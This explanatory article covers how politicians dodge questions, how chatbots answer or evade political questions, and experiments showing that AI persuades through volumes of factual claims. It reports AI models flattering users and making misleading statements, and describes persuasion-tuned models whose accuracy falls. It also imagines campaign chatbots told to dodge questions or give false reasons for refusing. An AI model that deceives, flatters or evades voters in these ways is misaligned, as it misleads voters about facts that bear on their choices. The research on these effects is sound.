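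Voters may meet the same candidate again at the next election, even years later, but a chatbot user who returns the next day may find that the developer has replaced the model. Jones and colleagues had to switch to GPT-5 for their last experiment because OpenAI had retired GPT-4.5. On the same questions, GPT-5 used flattery in 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5. When arguing for a wrong answer, however, it made misleading statements in 84% of conversations, compared with 66% for GPT-4.5. Users who had learned the old model's habits could not have safely assumed that the new one shared them.

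A campaign could also use a chatbot that talks with each voter only once, a few days before the election. A voter who believes its false claim that crime has doubled, and learns the truth after polling day, can't take back the vote and has no reason to talk with that chatbot again.

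## Evasive answers

A dodge is an answer to a different question from the one asked, given as if it were a reply. For example, a candidate asked about crime rates might talk confidently about the 200 police officers she has hired. If she claimed that crime had doubled, she might have to defend the figure later, but a rival may find nothing false to correct in her answer about hiring. The voter still won't know whether crime has gone up.

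Political advisers teach candidates to evade questions. In *Answers and Evasions*, Clayman (2001) describes an adviser who used a commercial break to coach Bill Clinton's running mate. The adviser suggested that if an interviewer brought up abortion, the candidate should say he wanted to talk about the new direction he and Clinton would take the country.

### Why listeners miss a dodge

*The Artful Dodger* (Rogers and Norton, 2011) explains why listeners can miss a dodge. People normally assume that a reply is relevant, so they don't check it against the question. Their attention is also limited, and they use much of it to judge whether the speaker seems likeable, trustworthy and able, as people do with photographs and silent clips. A reply on a similar subject sounds relevant enough, and by the end many listeners have forgotten the question.

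The researchers tested this in four experiments with a mock political debate. The first speaker always answered a question about education. The moderator then asked the second speaker about health care, the rising drug problem or, in one experiment, the War on Terror. He gave the same answer to every question, saying that he was glad to be asked and that too many Americans couldn't afford the care they needed. When 48 other people read this answer on its own, 94% recognised it as an answer about health care.

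Afterwards, listeners chose which of four subjects the moderator had asked the second speaker about. Rogers and Norton treated remembering the real question as detecting the dodge. The table shows how many people remembered it. (The first two figures for experiment 1 are for viewers who had no special instructions.)

| Experiment | Question about health care | Question about drugs | Additional condition |
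|---|---|---|---|
| 1: 333 people, video | 88% | 39% | 69% (drugs, viewers told to check for dodging) |
| 2: 243 people, audio | 82% | 54% | 70% (terrorism) |
| 3: 275 people, video | 84% | 67% | 84% (health care, halting answer) |
| 4: 288 people, video | 85% | 39% | 88% (drugs, question kept on screen) |

In the first experiment, the researchers also told some viewers to think about whether they liked the speakers. Only 25% of this group remembered the question about drugs, which is not significantly different from the 39% of viewers without instructions. Rogers and Norton take this as a sign that people judge the speaker by default, but each group had only about 50 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. The rise to 69% is better evidence that attention matters. People who had voted in the 2008 presidential election were no better at noticing the dodge than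 people who hadn't.

The second experiment tested how far a speaker can stray from the question. He gave the same answer about health care to a question about health care, one about drugs, or one about terrorism. His score was the average of four ratings from 1 to 6: how much listeners trusted him, how much they liked him, how honest he seemed, and how capable he seemed. He scored 3.46 on the health care question and 3.28 on the drug question, which is not a significant difference, but only 2.75 on the terrorism question. Among listeners who heard the terrorism question, those who remembered it tended to rate him lower (r = −0.49).

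In the third experiment, some viewers saw the speaker answer the question about health care in the same words but with added pauses, "um"s and "uh"s. They rated him 2.78, while viewers who saw him fluently dodge the question about drugs rated him 3.24. A politician without a good answer ready may make a better impression by smoothly answering a different question. The result is also evidence that hesitation harms a speaker's image, which the experiments on voice pitch could not test. But the averaged rating doesn't show whether he seemed less competent or just less likeable.

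In the fourth experiment, the text of the question stayed on the screen during the answer. This raised the share of viewers who remembered the question about drugs from 39% to 88%.

Remembering a question isn't quite the same as noticing a dodge. A listener who has forgotten the question can guess it from a relevant answer but will guess wrong after a dodge, which probably explains part of the gap between the first two columns of the table. A listener could also remember that the question was about drugs and still think the cost of care was a fair answer.

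### Ways of not replying

A dodge is one of several ways to avoid a question. In 1993, the psychologists Peter Bull and Kate Mayer published an analysis of eight television interviews with Margaret Thatcher and Neil Kinnock, the leader of the opposition. *Non-Replies in Interviews with Iranian Politicians* (Bahman and Lowe, 2021) reports that Thatcher failed to reply to 56% of the questions and Kinnock to 59%. Bull and Mayer sorted these non-replies into 11 categories. The table illustrates each category with a mayor's invented response to an interviewer's question, "Has crime gone up since you took office?"

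| Type of non-reply | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Ignores the question | "Our new library opens on Monday." |
| Acknowledges the question without answering it | "People are right to ask about that, and I take it very seriously." |
| Questions the question | "What do you mean by crime?" |
| Attacks the question | "You should be asking why the last mayor cut the police budget." |
| Attacks the interviewer | "Your programme never has a good word for this city." |
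| Declines to answer | "I won't comment before the police publish their figures." |
| Makes a political point | "We hired 200 officers, and our opponents voted against it." |
| Gives an incomplete reply | "Car theft has gone down." |
| Repeats an earlier answer | "As I said, we hired 200 officers." |
| Claims to have answered already | "I've dealt with that." |
| Apologises | "I'm sorry that anyone here feels unsafe." |

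Bull later added literalism to the list of techniques, as when an interviewer asks, "Can you tell us whether crime has gone up?" and the mayor replies, "Yes, I can." The list had grown to 43 techniques in *The analysis of political equivocation by British political leaders* (Bull, 2025). The categories also seem to apply outside Britain. Bahman and Lowe found eight kinds of non-reply in 30 English-language interviews with Iranian politicians.

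Politicians answer a smaller share of their questions than other people do, but they also get harder ones. Bull's *Slippery politicians?* (The Psychologist, 2003) reports that British party leaders directly answered 46% of the questions in 33 television interviews. The average was 79% in interviews with Princess Diana, Monica Lewinsky and the au pair Louise Woodward.

He explains the difference with a theory that Janet Bavelas and her colleagues developed about everyday conversation. People tend to be evasive when every possible answer would have bad consequences but the other person still expects a reply. If a friend asks whether you like an ugly present, you can lie, hurt the friend's feelings or say how thoughtful it was. When an interviewer asked Tony Blair whether he was ashamed of Britain's railways, "yes" would have embarrassed his government and "no" would have sounded absurd. Blair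 said he was "not proud" of them.

Bull compared the questions party leaders faced from professional interviewers and from members of the public during the 2001 general election. He judged that 58% of the interviewers' questions created this sort of conflict, compared with 19% of the public's. The leaders answered 47% of the interviewers' questions and 73% of the public's. This supports the theory, though the leaders may also have taken more care not to seem rude to voters.

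Some types of non-reply are harder to recognise than others. In *The evasive communicative style of Theresa May*, Bull distinguishes overt evasion, such as declining to answer, from covert evasion, which the speaker doesn't admit to. He found that in 23 sessions of Prime Minister's Questions, the weekly exchange in the British parliament, May answered only 11% of the opposition leader's questions. In 26% of her evasive responses, she answered a modified version of the question. Bull considers this perhaps the most covert technique, because it sounds like an answer. Rogers and Norton tested the same technique.

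### Whose dodges do voters notice?

Party loyalty may affect whether a voter notices that a candidate has dodged a question. *Effects of partisan bias on perceptions of evasion* (Clementson and Xie, 2020) draws on truth-default theory, which holds that people assume others are honest until something makes them suspicious, such as a reporter's challenge. People make this assumption more strongly about members of their own group, so a loyal voter should be slow to suspect her own party's candidate.

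In Ohio State News' *No, presidential candidates don't usually dodge tough questions*, Clementson suggests that Americans probably believe accusations of dodging when they keep hearing them from candidates they support. Clementson counted 51 such accusations in US presidential debates from 1996 to 2012, 26 by Democrats and 25 by Republicans. According to Scientific American, the accused candidate had gone off topic in only a third of these cases, and even then had mentioned the topic of the question.

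This study counted what candidates said but did not measure how voters reacted, so it can't confirm his explanation. Its test of evasion is also lenient. A mayor who is asked about crime rates and talks about police officers has stayed on the topic of crime without saying whether crime rates rose.

In another study, Clementson filmed an actor playing a politician with no obvious party, which made it harder for viewers' loyalties to influence them. The actor answered all of a reporter's questions in some versions and dodged one in others. Evasion tends to hurt politicians, according to *Politicians* (Fradera, 2017). In the health-care experiments, however, dodging a similar question did not hurt the speaker. The results are compatible if more of Clementson's viewers noticed the dodge.

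### Teaching software to recognise evasion

To study evasion on a larger scale, researchers have begun to build datasets of labelled answers. *SemEval-2026 Task 6* (Thomas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to detect evasion in interviews with US presidents. The main dataset has about 3,400 question-answer pairs from 287 interviews with George W. Bush, Barack Obama, Donald Trump and Joe Biden between 2006 and 2023. Three trained annotators labelled the pairs, supervised by an expert with a background in political science.

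The labels have two levels. The first records whether an answer is a clear reply, a clear non-reply or ambivalent. The second has nine categories, which *ttda704 at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) lists under the first three:

- **Clear reply:** explicit.
- **Ambivalent:** implicit, general, dodging, deflection, or partial.
- **Clear non-reply:** declining to answer, claiming ignorance, or asking for clarification.

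Explicit answers make up 31% of the dataset and dodging 21%, according to *SG-UniBuc-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026). But annotators often disagree about which category an answer belongs in. Their agreement was 0.64 on the three broad labels and 0.48 on the nine narrow ones, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was higher for *PolERo* (2026), a Romanian dataset with the same two levels, at 0.84 for the broad labels and 0.68 for the narrow ones.

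The competition attracted 124 teams, which tested their systems on 237 new pairs. The organisers used a score that balances missed cases against false alarms in each category, gives every category equal weight and has a maximum of 1. The best system scored 0.89 on the broad labels and 0.68 on the narrow ones. All five of the top systems for the broad labels relied on large language models. The winner first chose one of the nine narrow labels, then looked up which broad label it belonged to.

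These systems can help find possible evasions, but they can't settle whether a politician dodged. A system's answer counted as correct if it matched any annotator's label, so the scores are partly due to lenient grading. The systems also worked from transcripts, which leave out hesitation and facial expressions. Thomas and colleagues warn against using the systems' output on its own as evidence about a politician.

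### What chatbots do with political questions

Voters increasingly ask chatbots such questions. About half of American adults now use chatbots, according to a June 2026 survey cited in States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* (2026). A chatbot can avoid a political question in at least four ways. The table shows invented replies to a user who asks whether crime has gone up under the mayor.

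| Response | Invented example | Can the user tell that the question is unanswered? |
|---|---|---|
| Open refusal | "I can't discuss a candidate's record." | Yes |
| Referral | "The police publish crime figures on their website." | Usually |
| Balanced summary without an answer | "Supporters say the city feels safer, while critics disagree." | Not always |
| Answer to a nearby question | "The mayor has made safety a priority and hired 200 officers." | Only by comparing the reply with the question |

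A user who gets a disclosed refusal knows to look elsewhere, but a concealed dodge may lead the user to stop looking. A user who asked about crime, for example, may leave with the impression that it has fallen. A refusal can also deceive by giving a false reason. If a campaign instructs its chatbot to say it has no information about a scandal, the user can see that the question is unanswered but not why.

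AI systems that openly refuse a question often answer when the user rewords it. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Who should I vote for?* (2026) describes a Los Angeles voter who sent Claude a picture of her ballot and asked whom to vote for, which Claude declined to say. When she asked it to find well-regarded progressive groups and help her vote strategically, it advised her to choose the incumbent mayor, Karen Bass. In Georgia, ChatGPT at first resisted telling a voter which candidate was the most libertarian, but suggested one when he asked it to use the candidates' voting records. Neither chatbot was being evasive, because the voter changed the question in both cases.

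A chatbot can also explain a refusal and offer an alternative. *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (Javaid, 2026) quotes a West Virginia voter's conversation with ChatGPT before the midterms. ChatGPT told him it shouldn't tell him how to vote but could compare candidates by criteria he chose. When they discussed immigration, it said it had found less detailed material on one Senate candidate and had avoided assigning her typical Democratic positions without evidence, so he could tell what information was missing.

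However, chatbots don't refuse consistently. The day before the midterms, McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots were recommending candidates and getting voting facts wrong.

Referrals are most useful for practical questions, such as where to vote. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a banner that sends American users to TurboVote, a nonpartisan voting guide. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes a similar arrangement with links to official sources. States United Democracy Center examined nearly 1,000 AI responses about elections from late 2025 and early 2026, and found that chatbots directed voters to their state's official election website less than half the time. A missing referral isn't necessarily an evasion, though, since the chatbot may have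 answered the question itself.

Balanced summaries suit questions that depend on a voter's values, such as whether the city should spend more on police or on schools. Anthropic says it trains Claude to help people reach their own conclusions on political topics. But if a question has a factual answer, giving both sides can evade it. In 2024, Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reported that Claude had called allegations of voter fraud in Georgia "a complex political issue" without mentioning that several official reviews had upheld Biden's 2020 victory there.

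Chatbots debunked false narratives about three-quarters of the time in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). The remaining quarter could include vague answers as well as wrong ones.

**Answers to a nearby question** are the hardest to find because most of the audits measure something else. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes an audit in which the company Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. Forum AI judged that 90% of their answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, and nearly 36% contained a factual error. An evasive answer could pass all three tests. For example, the statement that the mayor hired 200 officers can be true, neutral and well sourced without answering the question.

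Measures of political balance also don't show how often a model answers the question. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, two models from earlier in 2026, scored 95% and 96% on a test of how impartially they engaged with views from across the political spectrum, but they could have scored that well while leaving some questions unanswered. OpenAI says it designs ChatGPT not to conceal relevant facts to nudge users. That would rule out some evasive answers, but stating the aim doesn't show how often ChatGPT gives them.

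Developers have a conflict like the one Bull describes in politicians. A chatbot that names a preferred candidate invites complaints of bias, but refusing too many questions makes it less useful. AI companies already face accusations from the right that their models are biased against conservatives, according to Tech Policy Press' *How OpenAI, Google and Anthropic plan to handle the 2026 US midterms*. A vague answer may therefore look safest. Campaigns that ran their own chatbots would have a more direct motive for evasion. Researchers and AI companies already expect such chatbots, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. A campaign could include the advice to "turn" a question in its chatbot's hidden instructions.

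### Testing whether users notice

None of these audits measured whether users notice when a chatbot dodges a question. The experiments by Rogers and Norton don't answer this either, because their participants watched a debate and did not ask the questions themselves. The researchers called for tests in direct conversation and saw reasons to expect either result. Someone who wants an answer may listen more carefully, but taking part in a conversation also uses attention.

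Chatbot users have some advantages over debate viewers. They write their own questions, so they should remember them better, and the question usually stays on the screen above the reply. But a long reply can push the question out of sight, and in a spoken conversation there may be nothing to look back at. A user may also know too little about the subject to see that a fluent, relevant-sounding reply has left something out.

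An experiment could adapt the debate design by keeping the facts in the reply the same and changing the question. Participants would use a chatbot to learn about the mayor of an invented city, so that nobody already knew the answers. The researchers would randomly assign them to four groups:

- **Direct answer.** Participants ask what the mayor has done about crime, and the chatbot says that she has hired 200 officers.
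- **Concealed dodge.** They ask whether crime has gone up, and get exactly the same reply.
- **Disclosed refusal.** They ask whether crime has gone up, and the chatbot says it can't tell them but adds that the mayor has hired 200 officers.
- **Control.** They ask about the city's parks.

After the conversation, participants would write down what they had learned about crime, then rate the mayor and the chatbot's competence. The researchers would also record who asked a follow-up question or opened a link to the police figures. They would wait until the end to ask whether the chatbot had answered the question, because asking earlier would prompt people to check, as the instructions did in the first debate experiment.

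Comparing the dodge with the direct answer would show whether users noticed that the dodge didn't answer their question. If 85% of people thought a direct answer had answered their question, the researchers would need about 120 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a drop to 70% after a dodge. Comparing the dodge with the disclosed refusal would show the effect of concealment, since both groups learn the same fact about the mayor. If people who got the dodge were more likely to believe that crime had fallen, or less likely to open the police figures, the dodge would have misled them even though it contained no false statements.

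## Large numbers of factual claims

When a voter asks about crime, a chatbot could reply within a second with a dozen figures on burglary, police numbers and crime in other cities. In recent experiments, AI systems persuaded people most when they made many factual claims, but the changes that made them more persuasive often made their claims less accurate.

### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

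In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with adults in Britain. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers report 76,977 participants, but some people took part more than once, so there were 42,357 individuals.

The study tested what a developer or campaign could change to make a model more persuasive. Larger models were slightly more persuasive, and each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6 points to its effect. Post-training could make a bigger difference. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people 3.5 points further than the August 2024 version, although the two were probably the same size.

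The researchers also tried two kinds of post-training for persuasion. First, they trained models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from their first experiment, which made no significant difference. They also trained a "reward model", a second program that predicts how far a reply will move someone's opinion. The chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and the reward model selected which one to send. This added 2.3 points to the effect of open models, which anyone can download and modify. Hackenburg and colleagues report that it raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the 2024 version of GPT-4o. Post-training increased persuasiveness by up to 51%.

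The models' persuasiveness also depended on their prompts, which were assigned at random from eight sets of instructions. Models told only to be as persuasive as they could had an average effect of 8.3 points. Those told to concentrate on facts and evidence had an effect of 10.6 points, or 27% more. Appealing to the listener's moral values and drawing out the listener's views before arguing, two strategies from research on human persuaders, did worse than the basic prompt. These strategies may still work for human persuaders, since listeners may find an AI less empathetic.

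Giving the model information about the listener, such as age, party and initial opinion, added only 0.4 points. A campaign would therefore have gained more by asking its chatbot for facts than by collecting data on each voter.

### Counting and checking the claims

To find out why some models and prompts worked better, the researchers counted the fact-checkable claims in more than 91,000 conversations. "Burglary has doubled since 2022, and the city has closed three police stations" makes two claims, while "Everyone deserves to feel safe" makes none. GPT-4o extracted 466,769 claims from the messages. A version of GPT-4o with web search then scored each claim from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate), and the researchers treated claims scoring above 50 as accurate.

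Two professional fact-checkers also counted the claims in 198 messages and rated their accuracy by hand. Their average counts correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.87, and their average accuracy scores at 0.84. GPT-4o therefore ranked the messages much as the fact-checkers did, though it could still have been consistently too strict or too lenient. All 198 messages came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so the comparison may be weaker evidence of how well GPT-4o rates messages from newer models that put more claims into each reply.

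Prompts that produced more claims tended to persuade more. The correlation was 0.77, but with only eight prompts it is very uncertain (95% interval: 0.09 to 0.99). Each additional claim was associated with a 0.30-point increase in persuasive effect. Across all combinations of model, training and prompt, claim density explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effects. Among models post-trained by their developers, it explained 75%.

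The researchers assigned prompts at random, so they can conclude that asking for facts made the models more persuasive. But they did not assign the number of claims, and a prompt that asks for evidence may also change how long the replies are, which arguments the model uses and how expert it sounds.

Newer models seem to make more claims. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested a more recent model with the same persuasion prompt and 60 of the same issue positions, and found 2.01 claims per message, compared with 0.70 in the 2025 experiments. The newer model is the most obvious explanation, but the researchers did not compare models directly, and the older average covers all eight prompts, most of which did not ask for facts.

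### More persuasive and less accurate

The automated checker rated 81% of the claims in the 2025 experiments as accurate, but accuracy tended to fall when persuasion rose. With the prompt that asked for facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other prompts. The share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. That version was also about 12.5 percentage points less accurate overall than the less persuasive 2024 version. The reward model reduced the accuracy of open models by 2.2 points.

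Hackenburg and colleagues then estimated that combining the most persuasive model, training and prompt would have an effect of 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average combination. The number of claims per conversation rose from 5.6 to 22.5, and the share of inaccurate ones from 16% to 30%. A conversation would therefore contain nearly seven inaccurate claims (0.30 × 22.5) instead of about one (0.16 × 5.6).

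Inaccurate claims seem more likely to be a by-product of producing many facts than a cause of persuasion. A model generating 25 facts may run out of accurate ones. Inaccurate claims could also persuade better, because a model can invent exactly the figure that would support its argument. But when researchers told a large Llama model to use made-up information, it was no more persuasive than when they simply asked for information. This was a weak test, though, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

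A second analysis compared conditions while holding the total number of claims constant. Conditions with a larger number of inaccurate claims were not more persuasive in any of the four sets of conversations, and in two sets they were less persuasive. One of those two sets included very small models, which were both less accurate and less persuasive than large ones, so its result doesn't prove that the errors made listeners less persuaded.

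More persuasion doesn't always require less accuracy. Training the open models to imitate persuasive conversations made their claims about 5 percentage points more accurate without making the models less persuasive. In their 2026 comparison of AI and human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues found that some models were more accurate on average than the humans, while others were far less accurate. But a campaign that selects a chatbot only for its effect on opinions could still choose an inaccurate one.

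### AI against expert humans

The 2025 experiments had no human persuaders. The 2026 comparison tested whether people with skill, practice and money at stake could persuade as well as AI. It used newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were instructed to persuade with facts. Listeners did not know whether they were writing to a person or an AI. The table shows the results for five groups of human persuaders.

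| Human persuaders | Background | Persuasive effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | Online survey workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 selected laypeople | Best of 1,154 people in a four-round persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | About 10,000 career conversations each (median) | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | Semifinalists or better at major international competitions, including 4 world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
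| 43 coached debaters | The same debaters after about eight hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had several advantages. They chose the ten policies in advance by vote, and the researchers paid them for about eight hours of research. The debaters also earned a bonus for each conversation, based on how well they did compared with the AI, and the best could win £1,000.

The coaching tool let the debaters read the AI's instructions and see how far each of their own conversations had moved the listener. They could also pick any point in an old conversation and see what the AI would have written. Coaching improved their effect by about 1 point, which was not statistically significant. (AI's lead over the uncoached debaters is 4.6 points when the researchers pool the AI results from the first three studies, and 6.0 points when they compare the debaters only with the AI persuaders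 in the same study.)

The researchers estimated a separate effect for each human persuader in the first two studies, and even the best, at 9.9 points, was 4 points below the AI. Among listeners who had opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

### Writing at human speed

The AI's most obvious advantage was how much it could write. To test whether this explained its lead, the researchers added a restricted AI that wrote replies about as short as the debaters' and waited about as long before sending them. The table compares the restricted AI with the unrestricted AI and the coached debaters.

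| Measure | Unrestricted AI | Restricted AI | Coached debaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words per reply | 294 | 55 | 59 |
| Seconds per reply | Less than 1 | 92 | 110 |
| Replies per conversation | 6.5 | 6.4 | 4.7 |
| Claims per conversation | About 37 | About 12 | About 4.6 |
| Effect compared with unrestricted AI, in points | – | −4.2 | −4.1 |

The restricted AI and the coached debaters were equally persuasive, with a difference of 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). So AI's lead over the best human group disappeared when it had to write like a person.

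Hackenburg and colleagues think that the number of claims explains this. If so, it is possible to estimate what the missing claims were worth. Halving 37 claims once gives 18.5, and halving them again gives about 9, so a fall from 37 to 12 is about 1.6 halvings:

log₂(37 ÷ 12) ≈ 1.6, and 4.2 ÷ 1.6 ≈ 2.6 points per halving

The results fit a fixed drop for each halving of the number of claims better than a fixed drop for each claim. At the 2025 rate of 0.30 points per claim, losing 25 claims would have reduced the effect by 7.5 points rather than 4.2. Each extra claim probably adds less once someone has read a dozen.

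The 2.6-point figure is only suggestive, because the restriction changed the length and speed of the replies as well as the number of claims. Listeners may have lost interest while waiting a minute and a half for each reply. A short reply also has less room to explain why a fact matters or to answer an objection.

Listeners' ratings give some support to the claims explanation. The restriction lowered their ratings of how much they had learned and how strong the arguments were by about 12 points each on a 100-point scale. Their ratings of how enjoyable the conversation was and how well understood they felt also fell, but only by 6 or 7 points, so the restriction affected more than the supply of facts.

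The coached debaters' results suggest that the number of claims can't be the whole explanation. Coaching added about 1.6 claims per conversation, a 54% increase, bringing the debaters to the 4.6 shown in the table. They matched the restricted AI with fewer than half as many claims. Going from the unrestricted AI's 37 claims to 4.6 means halving the number three times. At 2.6 points per halving, the debaters should have been 7.8 points behind the unrestricted AI, but they were only 4.1 points behind. Either each of the debaters' claims was more persuasive, or the delays and short replies hurt the restricted AI in ways other than limiting its claims.

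Researchers could separate these explanations by changing one feature at a time. For example, they could delay the AI's long replies without shortening them, or ask for 300-word replies that contain only two factual claims.

Typing also held the human persuaders back. The uncoached debaters averaged 54 words in 95 seconds, or about 34 words a minute, while people commonly speak at around 150. The platform stopped them from pasting in prepared text or typing while they waited for an answer. In a spoken conversation, an AI would have to talk slowly enough for people to follow, so its lead over a good human speaker might be smaller.

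### Confident wording or more claims

In the 2026 comparison, the difference between AI and human persuaders was less than 1 point and not statistically significant when the researchers adjusted for the number of claims and left out the restricted AI. AI's lead did not come from stronger wording. The AI persuaders used fewer maximizers, boosters and hedges than people did, and adjusting for all three did not shrink the lead.

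In the first two studies, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effects among 13 groups of human and AI persuaders. It predicted persuasion better than the number of words did. With only 13 groups, though, a few unusual ones could change the result.

This seems to contradict the quiz experiment by Liu and colleagues, in which maximizers accounted for about a fifth of Claude's lead over human persuaders. But the two experiments differed in several ways:

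- **Task.** The quiz takers chose between two answers, one of which was right. A question such as whether Charles Darwin sailed on the *Beagle* leaves little room for 37 relevant facts, so the persuader's apparent certainty may matter more. The policy discussions had no right answer and many relevant facts.
- **Models and instructions.** The quiz used Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 2024, with instructions to adapt to its partner's tone and avoid disclaimers. The policy discussions used newer models with instructions to provide information.
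- **Incentives.** Quiz takers could earn a bonus for accuracy, so they had a reason to look for signs that the persuader knew the answer. In the policy discussions, the bonuses went to the human persuaders, and listeners gained nothing by being right.

The quiz results are also compatible with an effect of volume, since the estimated effect of length was large but uncertain. The human persuaders wrote 14 words per question and Claude wrote 70, roughly the same ratio as between the debaters and the AI.

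For political opinions, the number of claims is therefore the better-supported explanation of AI's lead. In an experiment by Wu and colleagues, more detailed responses changed beliefs more, which also supports this explanation. But tone still matters, because hedging made those responses less persuasive.

### Reasons or a sign of expertise

A long list of factual claims could persuade in at least three ways, and Hackenburg and colleagues say they can't distinguish between these with their data. Each claim might add a little to the case. A longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular listener, such as a parent who cares about crime near schools but not about car theft. Or listeners might take the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing the claims.

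The last possibility is an example of what Petty and Cacioppo call the peripheral route. In a 1984 experiment, they gave students either three or nine arguments for a compulsory exam, and made the arguments either strong or weak. The quality of the arguments mattered more to students the exam would affect. The number mattered more to the other students, so people with little at stake can be impressed by many arguments even when the arguments are weak.

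A large number of claims may also make the persuader seem competent. In the 1981 exam study, strong arguments led students to rate the speaker as more qualified. Similarly, a voter who reads 37 figures about crime may conclude that the chatbot knows the subject and then accept its opinion on sentencing.

Listeners barely noticed when claims were false, which might suggest that they were responding to the number of claims. Inaccurate claims were linked as strongly as accurate ones to the feeling of having learned a lot, and about as strongly to changes of opinion. The number of accurate claims alone explained 75% of the variation between groups, compared with 89% for all claims.

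But a careful listener can also fall for a false claim. If a chatbot says that burglary has risen by 40% in a city the listener has never visited, they can't work out by thinking alone that the real figure is 4%. They may weigh the false figure as a reason, just as they would a true one. When people miss errors, it shows that they lacked the knowledge or time to check the claims, but it doesn't show how much they thought about them.

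Two other results are similarly ambiguous. AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more. Less knowledgeable people may rely more on cues, but they also have more to learn from a list of facts. Opinions based on a cue should also fade sooner, but AI's effects lasted at least as well as those of human persuaders.

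Researchers could settle the question by repeating the 1984 experiment with a chatbot, randomly varying the number and strength of its claims while keeping the replies the same length. If 12 weak claims persuaded as well as 12 strong ones, and better than 3 strong ones, listeners would probably be responding to the number of claims. If adding weak claims made no difference or made the replies less persuasive, listeners would be weighing the content. Researchers could also ask listeners how competent the chatbot seemed, to see whether the extra claims changed that impression.

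If people weigh each claim, correcting the false ones should weaken a misleading case and so help protect voters. If they respond mainly to the number of claims, correcting one figure would leave 36 others and the same impression of expertise.

### Why a 2025 review found no advantage for AI

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 results from 7 studies with 17,422 participants and found that AI and human persuaders were about equally effective. It included only experiments that compared language models directly with people.

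Because the studies used different scales, the researchers converted each result into Hedges' *g*, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers vary. The combined result was 0.02 in AI's favour (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09). If people's opinions had a standard deviation of 25 points on a 100-point scale, that would be a lead of half a point, and AI's 4.6-point lead over the elite debaters would be a *g* of about 0.18.

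The studies behind this average had very different results. AI did better in some experiments, and people did better in others. About 76% of the variation was beyond what chance would explain.

The review also covers only studies found by May 2025, before the 2026 comparison began. Five of the 12 results came from GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and the newest model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Hölbling and colleagues added the results in order of date, the early ones tended to favour humans and the later ones moved the average towards zero.

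The format of the experiments may matter as much as the age of the models. Seven of the 12 results came from single messages rather than conversations. Someone writing a single message can take the time to include as many facts as the AI does. In a live conversation, the AI can produce a 294-word reply before a person has typed a sentence. If AI's lead comes mainly from how much it can write in a given time, that lead should be small or absent with single messages. The tie between the restricted AI and the coached debaters fits this explanation.

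However, the review only weakly supports it. When the researchers compared the two formats alone, AI did not do significantly better in conversations than in single messages. Conversations had a clear advantage only when they also accounted for the model and the subject. That analysis estimated six numbers from 12 results, and Hölbling and colleagues warn that it may have fitted chance patterns in the data. It also implied that GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 were more persuasive than GPT-4, which is a reason to doubt it.

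The 2026 comparison is better evidence about current AI systems because it used newer models and stronger human opponents, and tested them all with the same method. It doesn't overturn the review's finding about short, prepared messages, which make up most of the review's data. A good human writer may do as well as AI on a campaign leaflet, but a campaign has more reason to use AI if it wants to argue with thousands of voters by text.

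## From experiments to real voters

Researchers pay people to talk with a persuader in online experiments, but a campaign has to find voters who will do it unpaid. Any change of mind also has to last until they vote. AI's large effects in experiments could therefore be very small in an election.

### How far campaigns usually move voters

Political scientists test ordinary campaigning with field experiments. A campaign contacts some randomly chosen voters, for example at the door or by phone, and researchers later compare them with voters it left alone. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 of these experiments. Their best estimate of the average effect on vote choice was zero. Contact long before election day could persuade voters, but the effect faded. A likely reason contact has so little effect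 is that voters in a general election know each candidate's party, which leaves little for a canvasser to add.

Advertising is slightly more effective, but Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, estimate that it realistically shifts vote choice by less than one percentage point.

Videos can look far more persuasive in a survey. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) asked 5,198 people whether illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower tuition that state colleges charge local residents. Some participants first watched a three-minute video of a teacher who supported the policy, and others discussed it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both raised support by about 13 points compared with an unrelated video. In a second experiment, with 5,267 people and three issues, a newer Claude model was no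 more persuasive than 30- to 60-second campaign advertisements.

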